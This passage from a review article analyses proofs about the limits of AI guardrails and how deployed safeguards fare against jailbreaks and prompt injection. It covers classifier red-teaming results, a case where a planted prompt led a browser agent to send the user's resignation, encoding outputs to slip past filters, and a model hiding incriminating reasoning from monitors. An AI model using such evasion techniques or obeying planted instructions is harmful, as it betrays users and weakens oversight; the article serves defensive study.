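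But a very close match is usually possible. For example, no analytic function can equal exactly 0 for every number between 0 and 1 and exactly 1 for every number between 2 and 3, but the analytic function 1/(1 + e^(−100(x − 1.5))) comes within about 2 × 10^−22 of both targets. The theorem rules out an exact match but sets no minimum error, so by itself it can't establish a trade-off between safety and usefulness large enough to matter in practice.

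The theorem also doesn't apply to a model whose calculation isn't analytic across the boundary between harmful and harmless inputs. For networks that switch abruptly between formulas or send different inputs to different components, Chen and colleagues apply their theorem only within regions where the formula and components stay the same. A network that handled harmful and harmless requests in different regions could meet both requirements exactly.

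### Removing the knowledge

Most of these results concern a model that can still produce the harmful answer. If it never learned how to make a particular weapon, a prompt might bring back its willingness to help but could not bring back the instructions. Wolf and colleagues' framework requires the bad source to have a negative score after every prompt, and the bad source in this model would fail that requirement if the score measures whether the help would work.

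A theorem about pretraining supports this approach indirectly. Su and colleagues prove that a model's average error on prompts about harmful concepts is at most its overall error divided by the share of training prompts about those concepts. If that share is 1% and the overall error is 0.1%, the model imitates the harmful material with an error of at most 10%. If the share is only 0.1%, the limit rises to 100% and guarantees nothing. After most of the harmful material is removed, the theorem therefore no longer shows that the model must have learned it. The model may still have learned it, because models generalise and can sometimes work out a missing step from chemistry or programming material that nobody would want to remove.

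Removing information from the training data is also much better suited to preventing some kinds of harm than others. Building a weapon can depend on specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents, but a model that understands ordinary language can insult people, lie or obey planted instructions without any rare knowledge. Software flaws are a harder case because repairing one takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting it. A model that can search the web or read documents the user supplies may also recover the information its developers removed.

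## Guardrails around a model: proofs that some input always gets through

Because some prompts can bring back behaviour that training suppressed, developers also put guardrails around their models. *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, presents a proof that guardrails have limits too. Apostol Vassilev, the scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) who wrote it, says there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". NIST announced the proof in June.

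### Vassilev's argument from Gödel and Chaitin

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin gave a version about the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but most strings of a million random bits have no program much shorter than themselves. Chaitin showed that a proof checker can never confirm that a string lacks a much shorter program if the string's shortest program is much longer than the checker.

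Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker, which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, he considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". The argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
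2. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order of length. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, the program outputs that prompt and stops.
3. The number n appears only once in this program and takes about log₂ n bits to write. If n is a million, that is 20 bits. If the rest, including the checker, takes 100,000 bits, the whole program has 100,020.
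4. If the program ever stopped, it would output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. But it is such a program itself. It therefore never stops, and the checker never accepts a proof of the statement, even for the prompts of which it is true.

This reasoning is valid, but the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and a guardrail doesn't need to prove it. A filter that blocks every message containing the word "bomb" catches infinitely many prompts with one rule, without calculating the length of the shortest program that would print each one. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow from the theorem.

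The second step assumes that a program can list all the forbidden prompts up to a given length, and such a program could also block them. Listing all strings instead would avoid this assumption but wouldn't connect the unprovable statement to harm.

A system that refuses every prompt is the simplest counterexample to Vassilev's theorem. Chaitin's argument applies to it as much as to any other system, yet no prompt gets through. Vassilev's theorem doesn't require the guardrail to let useful requests pass, as a correct theorem would have to.

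Real models have a context window, a limit on how much text they can read at once, so they accept only finitely many prompts. Vassilev's second theorem covers this situation in two cases. In the first, each forbidden prompt has a short program that outputs it. The statement is then false for all of these prompts, so the checker cannot prove it. The second case repeats the original argument, but n can no longer grow without limit. A program can always print a prompt by storing it in full, so the statement can be true only if n is less than about the length of the longest prompt. For a window of a million tokens, at four characters each, that length is about 32 million bits.

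The contradiction also requires n to exceed the length of the program in the second step, which contains the checker. A guardrail that is a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits to write down. Unless someone can compress it about 500-fold, no value of n meets both conditions, and the argument fails. Vassilev also points out, correctly, that nobody could test every prompt that fits in such a window, but a rule can cover prompts that nobody has tested.

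The proof also doesn't show how common the failing prompts are or how hard they are to find. Vassilev acknowledges that it gives attackers no method for finding them. The attacks he cites are better evidence than the proof for his advice to keep searching for weaknesses and updating guardrails. In one large public competition, only about 3% of attacks on AI agents succeeded, but 10 to 100 attempts were usually enough to make an agent break its rules.

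### Which policies a guard can enforce exactly

Computability theory limits guardrails, but the limit depends on the policy. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) studied guards that read a model's output and either block it or pass it. They defined a policy as a set of forbidden texts. A policy is decidable if some program can determine in finite time whether any given text is in the set. An exact guard blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. They proved that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

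If a program can decide the policy, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard makes the policy decidable. To find out whether a text is forbidden, someone can run the model on one prompt after another, with every possible random choice, until it produces that text, and then check the guard's verdict.

If the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many texts. If a guard misclassified only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and get an exact guard, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard that lets no forbidden text through must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

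A finite guardrail can perfectly enforce a ban on listed phrases, whatever the prompt, because the ban is decidable. This contradicts the general claim that NIST announced. Policies against false arithmetic statements, or against programs that do something harmful when run, are undecidable in general.

Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error. A guard may be wrong about infinitely many texts that no user ever sees. If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a table with the correct verdict for each would in principle be an exact guard for any fixed policy, though it might be far too large to build.

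Even an exact guard may not prevent harm. Amer and colleagues cite a result by Glukhov and colleagues that filtering short outputs can fail when the recipient can decode them. For example, a guard can block every banned phrase and still let the same instructions through in cipher.

### Rewriting prompts: the defence trilemma

Some guardrails rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Bhatt and colleagues give each prompt a score for how badly it makes the model behave, and count the prompt as safe if the score is below a threshold. They proved that a rewriting step cannot have all three of these properties:

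- It is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It turns every prompt into a safe one.

They assume that the score varies continuously, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it doesn't fall into separate pieces.

The proof relies on the step being continuous. Because the step leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it must also leave unchanged any prompt that safe prompts come arbitrarily close to. At least one such prompt must lie outside the safe region, since otherwise the safe prompts and the rest would form two separate pieces. Its score can't be below the threshold, because it isn't safe, and can't be above it, because safe prompts come arbitrarily close. Its score therefore equals the threshold, and the model receives it unchanged.

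So far the theorem guarantees only that an input exactly at the threshold gets through. Suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1, its score is that same number, and the threshold is 0.5. A continuous step that leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But it can lower every number above 0.5 to exactly 0.5, so the model never receives anything higher. If the threshold is low enough that the model's behaviour at 0.5 is harmless, nothing dangerous gets through. Bhatt and colleagues accept that in such cases their theorem is "true but harmless".

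The proof that some prompts stay truly unsafe requires scores to rise faster than the rewriting step can lower them. Suppose the step leaves a prompt z at the threshold unchanged and stretches distances by a factor of at most K. A prompt at distance d from z then ends up within Kd of z, so the step moves it by at most (K + 1)d. If each unit of such movement changes the score by at most ℓ, the step can lower the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. A prompt that scores above the threshold by more than this remains unsafe.

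If K and ℓ are both 1, for example, the step can lower the score of a prompt 0.1 away from z by at most 0.2. If scores rise from z at a rate of 5 per unit of distance, that prompt starts 0.5 above the threshold and stays at least 0.3 above it. Bhatt and colleagues estimated roughly these values for Llama-3-8B and an imagined defence. But ℓ depends on the direction in which the step moves prompts. If that is the direction in which scores fall fastest, ℓ can equal the steepest slope anywhere, and then no prompt meets the condition.

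The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with prompts that varied in how indirectly they asked for unsafe content and how much they appealed to authority, and arranged the results on a grid. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They then simulated rewriting steps that moved prompts across the grid. When a step could move a prompt by one cell, 55 cells remained unsafe. With a reach of five cells, 3 remained unsafe, and with a reach of eight, none did. These steps jump from cell to cell, so they aren't continuous and the theorem doesn't cover them.

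The researchers also built a smooth step that met the theorem's condition. It moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which scores fell fastest, and left 68 cells unsafe, including all three that the theorem had predicted. This confirms the theorem for a defence that a developer would have little reason to build.

Real prompts are also strings of discrete symbols, so they don't form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues fill the gaps between them with a continuous score that matches the observed scores. The theorem then applies to the filled-in space, but the point at the threshold may be an added one that nobody can type as a prompt.

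They also prove a theorem for finite sets of prompts. If a rewriting step leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. An unsafe prompt becomes a safe one, and that safe prompt also stays as it is, so both end up the same. The defence works by losing this information. If a guardrail replaces every dangerous request with an instruction to decline politely, no dangerous request gets through, but the model can no longer see what the user asked, so anyone who wants to investigate attacks must record the requests first. Recognising dangerous requests is the difficult part, and neither theorem addresses it.

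Bhatt and colleagues exclude other defences from their result: changes to training or model architecture, blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters, and human review. The theorem also requires some prompts to be unsafe. In their earlier measurements, GPT-5 Mini never scored above 0.5, so the theorem didn't apply at that threshold. In a later test with the threshold at 0.3, 7 of the 14 cells they filled were unsafe.

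Filters that reject prompts can fail for a different reason, which is that they use much less computation than the model they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, possibly contrived ones, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

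### Checking a whole system in advance

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no program can determine, for every AI system, whether the system will always behave well. This limits what developers can verify before release, as an alternative to screening each prompt. The proof assumes that someone has already written a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A verifier would have to determine whether all of a system's outputs will satisfy the judge.

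Suppose such a verifier exists and is always right. A programmer could then write a system that runs the verifier on its own code, produces an unacceptable output if the verdict is "aligned", and produces only acceptable outputs if the verdict is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong either way, so it can't exist. This is a case of Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for all programs, any question about their behaviour that has different answers for different programs. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues had made a related argument about deciding whether a machine will harm people in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021).

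The problem also arises for programs that don't refer to themselves. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true. If the program is unsafe, running it for long enough would reveal the violation, but no amount of running could show that it is safe.

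More generally, Pérez-Acle proved that for a rule such as "never perform this action", a gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation, but no method can confirm every safe program. For other rules, such as "never reveal a secret" or "eventually answer every request", no method can confirm every violation either.

A time limit makes all these rules checkable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than running the program in every case. If it were, a program could run the checker on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that this difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it and is not typical of programs in general.

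### Systems that someone can check

All these theorems concern a checker that must handle every program. A developer needs to check only one system and can design it to be easier to check, for example by giving it no access to a forbidden action. A gatekeeper can also refuse whatever it cannot verify. Pérez-Acle suggests that it needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The gatekeeper can then reject the Goldbach program without solving the conjecture.

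Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties and ensuring that every system halts. An ordinary neural network of fixed size already halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, a verifier could in principle decide whether the network has a given property by running it on all 2^L inputs. This is impractical, because even a 600-character prompt, at 8 bits per character, has about 10^1,445 possible values.

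A method that takes less work is to run the judge on each output as the system produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a fixed answer that the judge accepts. Every answer the system returns therefore satisfies the judge, however unreliable the network is. Melo and colleagues concede that writing the judge is the main difficulty. Part of that difficulty follows from the theorem of Amer and colleagues that when a model can produce any text, an exact judge exists only if the policy is decidable.

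Putting a model in a loop can bring the original problem back. An AI agent may call a language model repeatedly, and nothing guarantees that the agent will stop, even if each call does. Limiting the number of steps guarantees that it stops, which makes it possible to decide whether the agent is aligned but doesn't ensure that it is.

### Broader claims that alignment is impossible

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a guarantee for a finite, halting system may stop holding as soon as the system modifies itself. He concedes that a verifier can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though this may take impractically long. But he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that only systems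 whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting guarantees, and that such systems are no longer general.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to modifications instead of programs, so a similar reply is possible. A fixed judge that screens every output keeps its guarantee however much the model changes, as long as the model always halts and cannot alter the judge. Gumbau Mezquita counts such devices as sacrifices, because they either restrict how a system may change or weaken some other part of the guarantee. These sacrifices may well be large, but a developer can choose to make them.

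*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes further and calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible", though it later states that its results are "not a declaration of impossibility". Its central argument is that developers use machine learning because they can't list every rule for good behaviour, yet training a safe model would require examples that cover every rule. This overlooks the ability of models to generalise from examples to cases that nobody listed. They sometimes generalise badly, which is a reason to doubt that they will be perfectly safe but doesn't make perfect safety logically impossible.

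Yao supports the argument with five groups of theorems. The first is meant to show that safe policies have zero volume among all possible settings of a network, so that training will almost never find one. But the proof sketch shows only that the boundary between safe and unsafe settings has zero volume. The safe settings themselves could still have positive volume, just as a disc has area even though its edge has none. In an experiment, Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) met the safety threshold. If safe policies of this kind had zero volume, a random sample would almost certainly contain none.

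A related calculation counts only one function as safe. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow 2^1,024 functions, so the safe share is tiny. But two assistants that word the same recipe differently are different functions, and both can be safe. Training also selects for good behaviour instead of picking functions at random, so a tiny safe share doesn't show that training will miss it.

Another theorem is that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard, in the worst case, as checking whether a logical formula is true for every combination of inputs. The theorem applies to a verifier that must handle every policy, so, as with Rice's theorem, a developer can avoid the problem by choosing a system whose structure makes checking easier.

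Yao's remaining arguments rely more on assumptions about the world. One argument is that learning to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster takes more than a million real-world samples, but developers can write or simulate examples without waiting for disasters. Yao also asserts that safety rules contain more information than any feasible network can store, and that improving capability generally makes safety worse. The proof sketches for these claims give reasons they might be true but don't prove them for real networks.

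One of the paper's smaller theorems, which is sound, shows that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all but fails badly on another input. Something similar happened with the network that correctly classified 20 million points on two spheres but still had errors close to typical points. But the theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether a particular system is one depends on how its developers designed and trained it, and test results alone cannot settle the question.

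## Safeguards in deployed products: raising the cost of attacks and limiting the damage

The theorems about guardrails don't show how much work it takes to find an input that gets through. Developers measure this by paying people to attack their products. When attacks keep succeeding, a developer can try to make the next one harder or limit the damage a successful one does.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

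*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrails that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. An untrained person trying to build a weapon would need correct answers to many questions and couldn't recognise a wrong one, so getting an occasional answer would help very little.

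They trained the classifiers in four stages:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model that had no training in refusal wrote questions of every kind on the list, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Other programs translated and reworded these examples, and a model wrote imitation attacks based on descriptions of known ones.
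4. The researchers trained two further language models on all this material, together with ordinary harmless text. One screens the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, keeps estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate passes a threshold.

If a new danger appears, the researchers can edit the constitution and generate new training data.

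Sharma and colleagues then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours on it. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, and nobody got more than six that were about as detailed as an unprotected model's. An error in the surrounding software made one report look like a success, because the software kept delivering up to 128 tokens (pieces of words) after the classifier had triggered.

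The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks that it hadn't seen in training. It refused more than 95% of them, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%. It also raised the share of refused requests in Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These modest increases were measured on the practical version, while the impressive result against human attackers came from the prototype.

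### A much cheaper successor

Further testing found serious weaknesses in the design with two separate classifiers. One was that the output classifier saw the answer without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the question and answer together, and then looked for ways to run it with less compute.

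Their final system works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which adds up numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes, each multiplied by a learned weight. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier of only 4 billion parameters. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage. The proof by Ball and colleagues about filters that run much faster than the model doesn't cover such a probe, because the probe uses the model's own computation.

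Combining the probe's score with the separate classifier's also caught more attacks than either score did alone. Their rankings of attacks were less similar than those of two separate classifiers, so each could catch some attacks that the other missed.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table gives compute use relative to the earlier design, which is set at 100.

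| Version | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Per million attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, two classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

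The final design uses much less computing than the earlier one. If the earlier design still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, the final one would add less than 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Little of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% in 2025 is due to the new architecture, since the researchers' own version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%.

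Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find and wasn't a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but paid testing of the two-stage version without a probe hadn't found a universal jailbreak either, and experts outside the programme did find some, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. When paid testing finds no universal jailbreak, the result is therefore better evidence of how hard one is to find than of whether one exists.

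An attack that gets past the safeguards may also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of the kinds that had evaded the earlier classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues don't rely on this protection, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could develop methods that impair the model less.

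### How many hours experts needed

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, measures safeguards by how long experts take to defeat them. The institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, often with their developers. It compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer a range of questions about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a newly invented attack. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

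These are only two systems, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended topics. Other recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and a system that resisted for hours on biology was often much easier to break on other subjects. Models with published weights are the hardest to protect, because anyone who downloads one can easily undo its refusal training and switch off any filters.

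More capable models were not much better at resisting attacks. Using data from a public competition, the institute found that a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance. The institute attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into their defences.

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. This is a good reason to expect one in the next system, but it doesn't prove that every possible system must have one. Each attack exposes a flaw in a particular combination of training, filters and thresholds, which the developer can change. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours shows that such changes can make flaws much harder to find. It doesn't show whether fewer flaws remain, since an expert might need seven hours to break a system whether it has one obscure flaw or thousands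 of equally obscure ones.

Delaying attackers can be valuable even if someone eventually gets past the safeguards. Building a model with any given ability tends to get cheaper, so the institute expects that it will be very hard to ensure that every model with a dangerous ability is well defended. Strong safeguards on the leading models postpone when that ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and defenders time to prepare.

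### Safeguards on the models of 2026

Later releases show that strong protection can still inconvenience ordinary users. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model whose safeguards send questions on some topics, including parts of cybersecurity, to a less capable model. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, they activate in less than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries that Cunningham's final system refused, because a session can contain many queries and the newer safeguards cover more subjects.

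Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported at the start of July that a jailbreak had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted US export controls, and that Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a technique that nobody has tried yet.

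Anthropic also uses access rules to reduce the conflict between blocking attackers and serving researchers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The public version can then be stricter because legitimate specialists can apply for the other one, although Anthropic has to judge applicants correctly.

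OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, also describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks and prompt injections than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rates. In another post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. Separate classifiers and account monitoring provide further protection.

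Robustness doesn't always improve from one version to the next. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, describes mixed results compared with Mythos 5. The newer model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Adding the safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website improved the model's answers.

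### Why prompt injection is harder to cure than SQL injection

The classifiers described so far screen for dangerous subjects, so they are of limited help against prompt injection. An attacker may plant an instruction to do something ordinary, such as forwarding a document, that is harmful only because the user didn't ask for it.

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and after a decade of breaches, better defaults made them rare on websites. That fix depended on keeping commands separate from data, which a language model doesn't do.

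Developers can label some passages as data or train the model to prioritize its instructions. David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder, but he sees them as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't inherently make one. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely.

He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an older computer security term for a program that misuses its own powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose an office print server can open every file in the company, and a trainee who isn't allowed to read the payroll asks the server to print it. If the server checks only its own permissions, it will print the file. The usual fix is to check the permissions of the person who made the request.

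A model can't reliably do the same check, because it has to work out from the text who is asking for what, and an attacker can write text that misleads it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He thinks developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion in a language model.

OpenAI reached a similar position in the same month. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns a browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. The company says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult.

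OpenAI's main response is to make attacks harder. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model proposes a text to plant, gets a simulation of how the agent would react, and revises the text several times. It also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. In one of the attacks it found, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against these attacks and released the improved version to all users.

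This is adversarial training again, so it protects best against attacks like those the search has found. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, objects that such testing catches obvious failures but leaves the underlying problem in place until there are clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

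How often attacks succeed depends heavily on where the model is working. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, even without added safeguards, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's February 2026 system card. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

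If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would pass 78.6% after eight attempts. The actual rise was slower, which suggests that some test cases were easy to attack while others resisted through nearly all 200 tries. A single average can hide this difference. Opus 4.6 is no longer current, but its figures show why the success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do.

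David C writes that there is a "good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was, because of how current language models work. Neither he nor OpenAI offers a proof that it can't be fixed, and a new kind of model that kept instructions and data separate throughout its calculations could make his reason obsolete. Until one exists, his explanation and the continuing successful attacks are good grounds for designing products as if the model will sometimes obey the wrong person.

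### An email assistant with shrinking permissions

If a model can be deceived, the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. David C therefore recommends putting limits in ordinary software, outside the model. He considers the 2025 paper on CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH, one of the first major publications to approach prompt injection through system design. His simplest rule, which comes from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce the model's privileges to those of the sender.

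Suppose Maria has an assistant that can search her mailbox, open her files and send email. She asks for a summary of her unread messages, and one of them, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward her tax documents. A system that follows the rule could work like this:

1. Before the model sees the message, an ordinary program checks who sent it and looks up what that person may do. A stranger may write to Maria, but may not search her mailbox, open her files or send email in her name.
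2. The program disconnects the corresponding tools. The model can still write a summary on Maria's screen.
3. The model reads the message, is taken in by it and tries to forward the documents.
4. The program rejects the attempt, because forwarding isn't on the list of permitted actions.

The fourth step does not depend on how the message is worded. If the program works correctly and has identified the sender, no email from a stranger can make the assistant forward the documents while it is reading that email. This holds for every possible email, including those no tester has thought of, and none of the classifiers described above can guarantee that. Current methods may be unable to prevent the model's mistake, but the system reliably prevents one of its worst consequences.

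This restriction rules out some of the tasks Maria might most like to delegate. She can't ask the assistant to answer each customer with a delivery date from her order records, because it loses access to the records when it reads a customer's message. She also can't ask it to pay the invoices that arrive by email.

A more elaborate design could restore some of these tasks by settling the action before the model reads any outside text. If Maria asks the assistant to send today's invoices to her accountant, the program can fix the recipient from her own words. A stranger's message can then supply an invoice but can't change where it goes. This doesn't work when the next step depends on what a message says, as when Maria tells the assistant to deal with whatever has come in. OpenAI warns users against such broad requests and recommends that they keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't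 need. Its agent also asks for confirmation before some important actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, but that helps only if the user reads the request carefully.

Several problems remain even when the permissions work perfectly:

- The summary may be false. If a deceived model tells Maria that her bank has a new telephone number, she may ring it herself, and no restriction on the assistant's tools will stop her.
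- Planted text can outlive the message. If the assistant saves its summary and reads it the next day with full permissions, an instruction copied into the summary could take effect then. The software has to keep track of everything derived from a stranger's message and go on treating it as untrusted.
- A sender is not always the author. A trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email, in which case the assistant should have only the stranger's permissions.
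- A person has to write the list of permissions, and a mistake in the list would give an attacker whatever power it wrongly allows.

Limited permissions can also make attacks easier to notice. David C expects that an attacker will usually need several tries to refine an attack, so he advises developers to log the model's tool calls and investigate those that fail. Maria's system logs every rejected attempt to forward a file. Ordinary software writes the log, so it doesn't depend on the model explaining itself honestly. That is an advantage over monitors that read a model's written reasoning, where OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information.

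## Which results carry over to language models

Most of the theorems concern classifiers, rewriting steps or idealised programs. Whether one applies to a chatbot usually depends on a single assumption.

| Result | Systems it covers | Decisive assumption | Do language models meet it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors close to most inputs (Gilmer, Shafahi, Mahloujifar, Fawzi and their colleagues) | Classifiers of any design | Inputs spread out widely, under a distance that tracks meaning | Unknown, because text has no such distance | Nothing yet about jailbreaks |
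| Accuracy against robustness (Tsipras and colleagues) | Any classifier on one artificial task | An attacker can make one class look like the other | In part, because honest and malicious users can send the same words | Some conflict between helping and refusing |
| Cost of robustness (Schmidt, Bubeck and their colleagues; Bubeck and Sellke) | Learning methods and smooth models | Data of a particular artificial or widely spread kind | Nobody has shown it | Robustness may cost more, by an unknown amount |
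| False statements (Kalai and Vempala; Kalai and colleagues) | Calibrated language models | Calibration, and facts that no rule predicts | Roughly, until later training changes them | Base models make errors that abstaining can avoid |
| Contradicted answers (Xu and colleagues) | Any list of models that a program can produce | The truth may depend on what the models answer | No | Nothing about how often models err |
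| Prompts that revive bad behaviour (Wolf and colleagues) | Models that contain a persistently bad source | Training leaves that source some weight | Not established | A short prompt is enough, if the assumption holds |
| Chance of a jailbreak (Su and colleagues) | Models with a fixed list of answers | Rewording can shift the answers far enough | Unknown | A high chance only if training hasn't concentrated behaviour |
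| Exact refusal (Chen and colleagues) | Models with very smooth calculations | Safety requires an exact match | Only within some regions | A very close match remains possible |
| Rewriting guardrails (Bhatt and colleagues) | Continuous rewriting steps | Prompts form a connected space | Only if one fills the gaps between prompts | A borderline prompt gets through, perhaps harmlessly |
| Universal checkers (Amer, Melo and their colleagues; Pérez-Acle) | Checkers for every text or program | No limit on length or running time | Not if developers set limits | No universal checker, though one system may be checkable |

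### Text has no agreed distance

The concentration theorems need a distance under which small changes preserve the right answer. Counting changed letters doesn't work for text, because adding two letters turns "Which medicines are safe to mix?" into "Which medicines are unsafe to mix?", which calls for the opposite answer. Translating the question into French changes almost every letter but leaves the answer the same.

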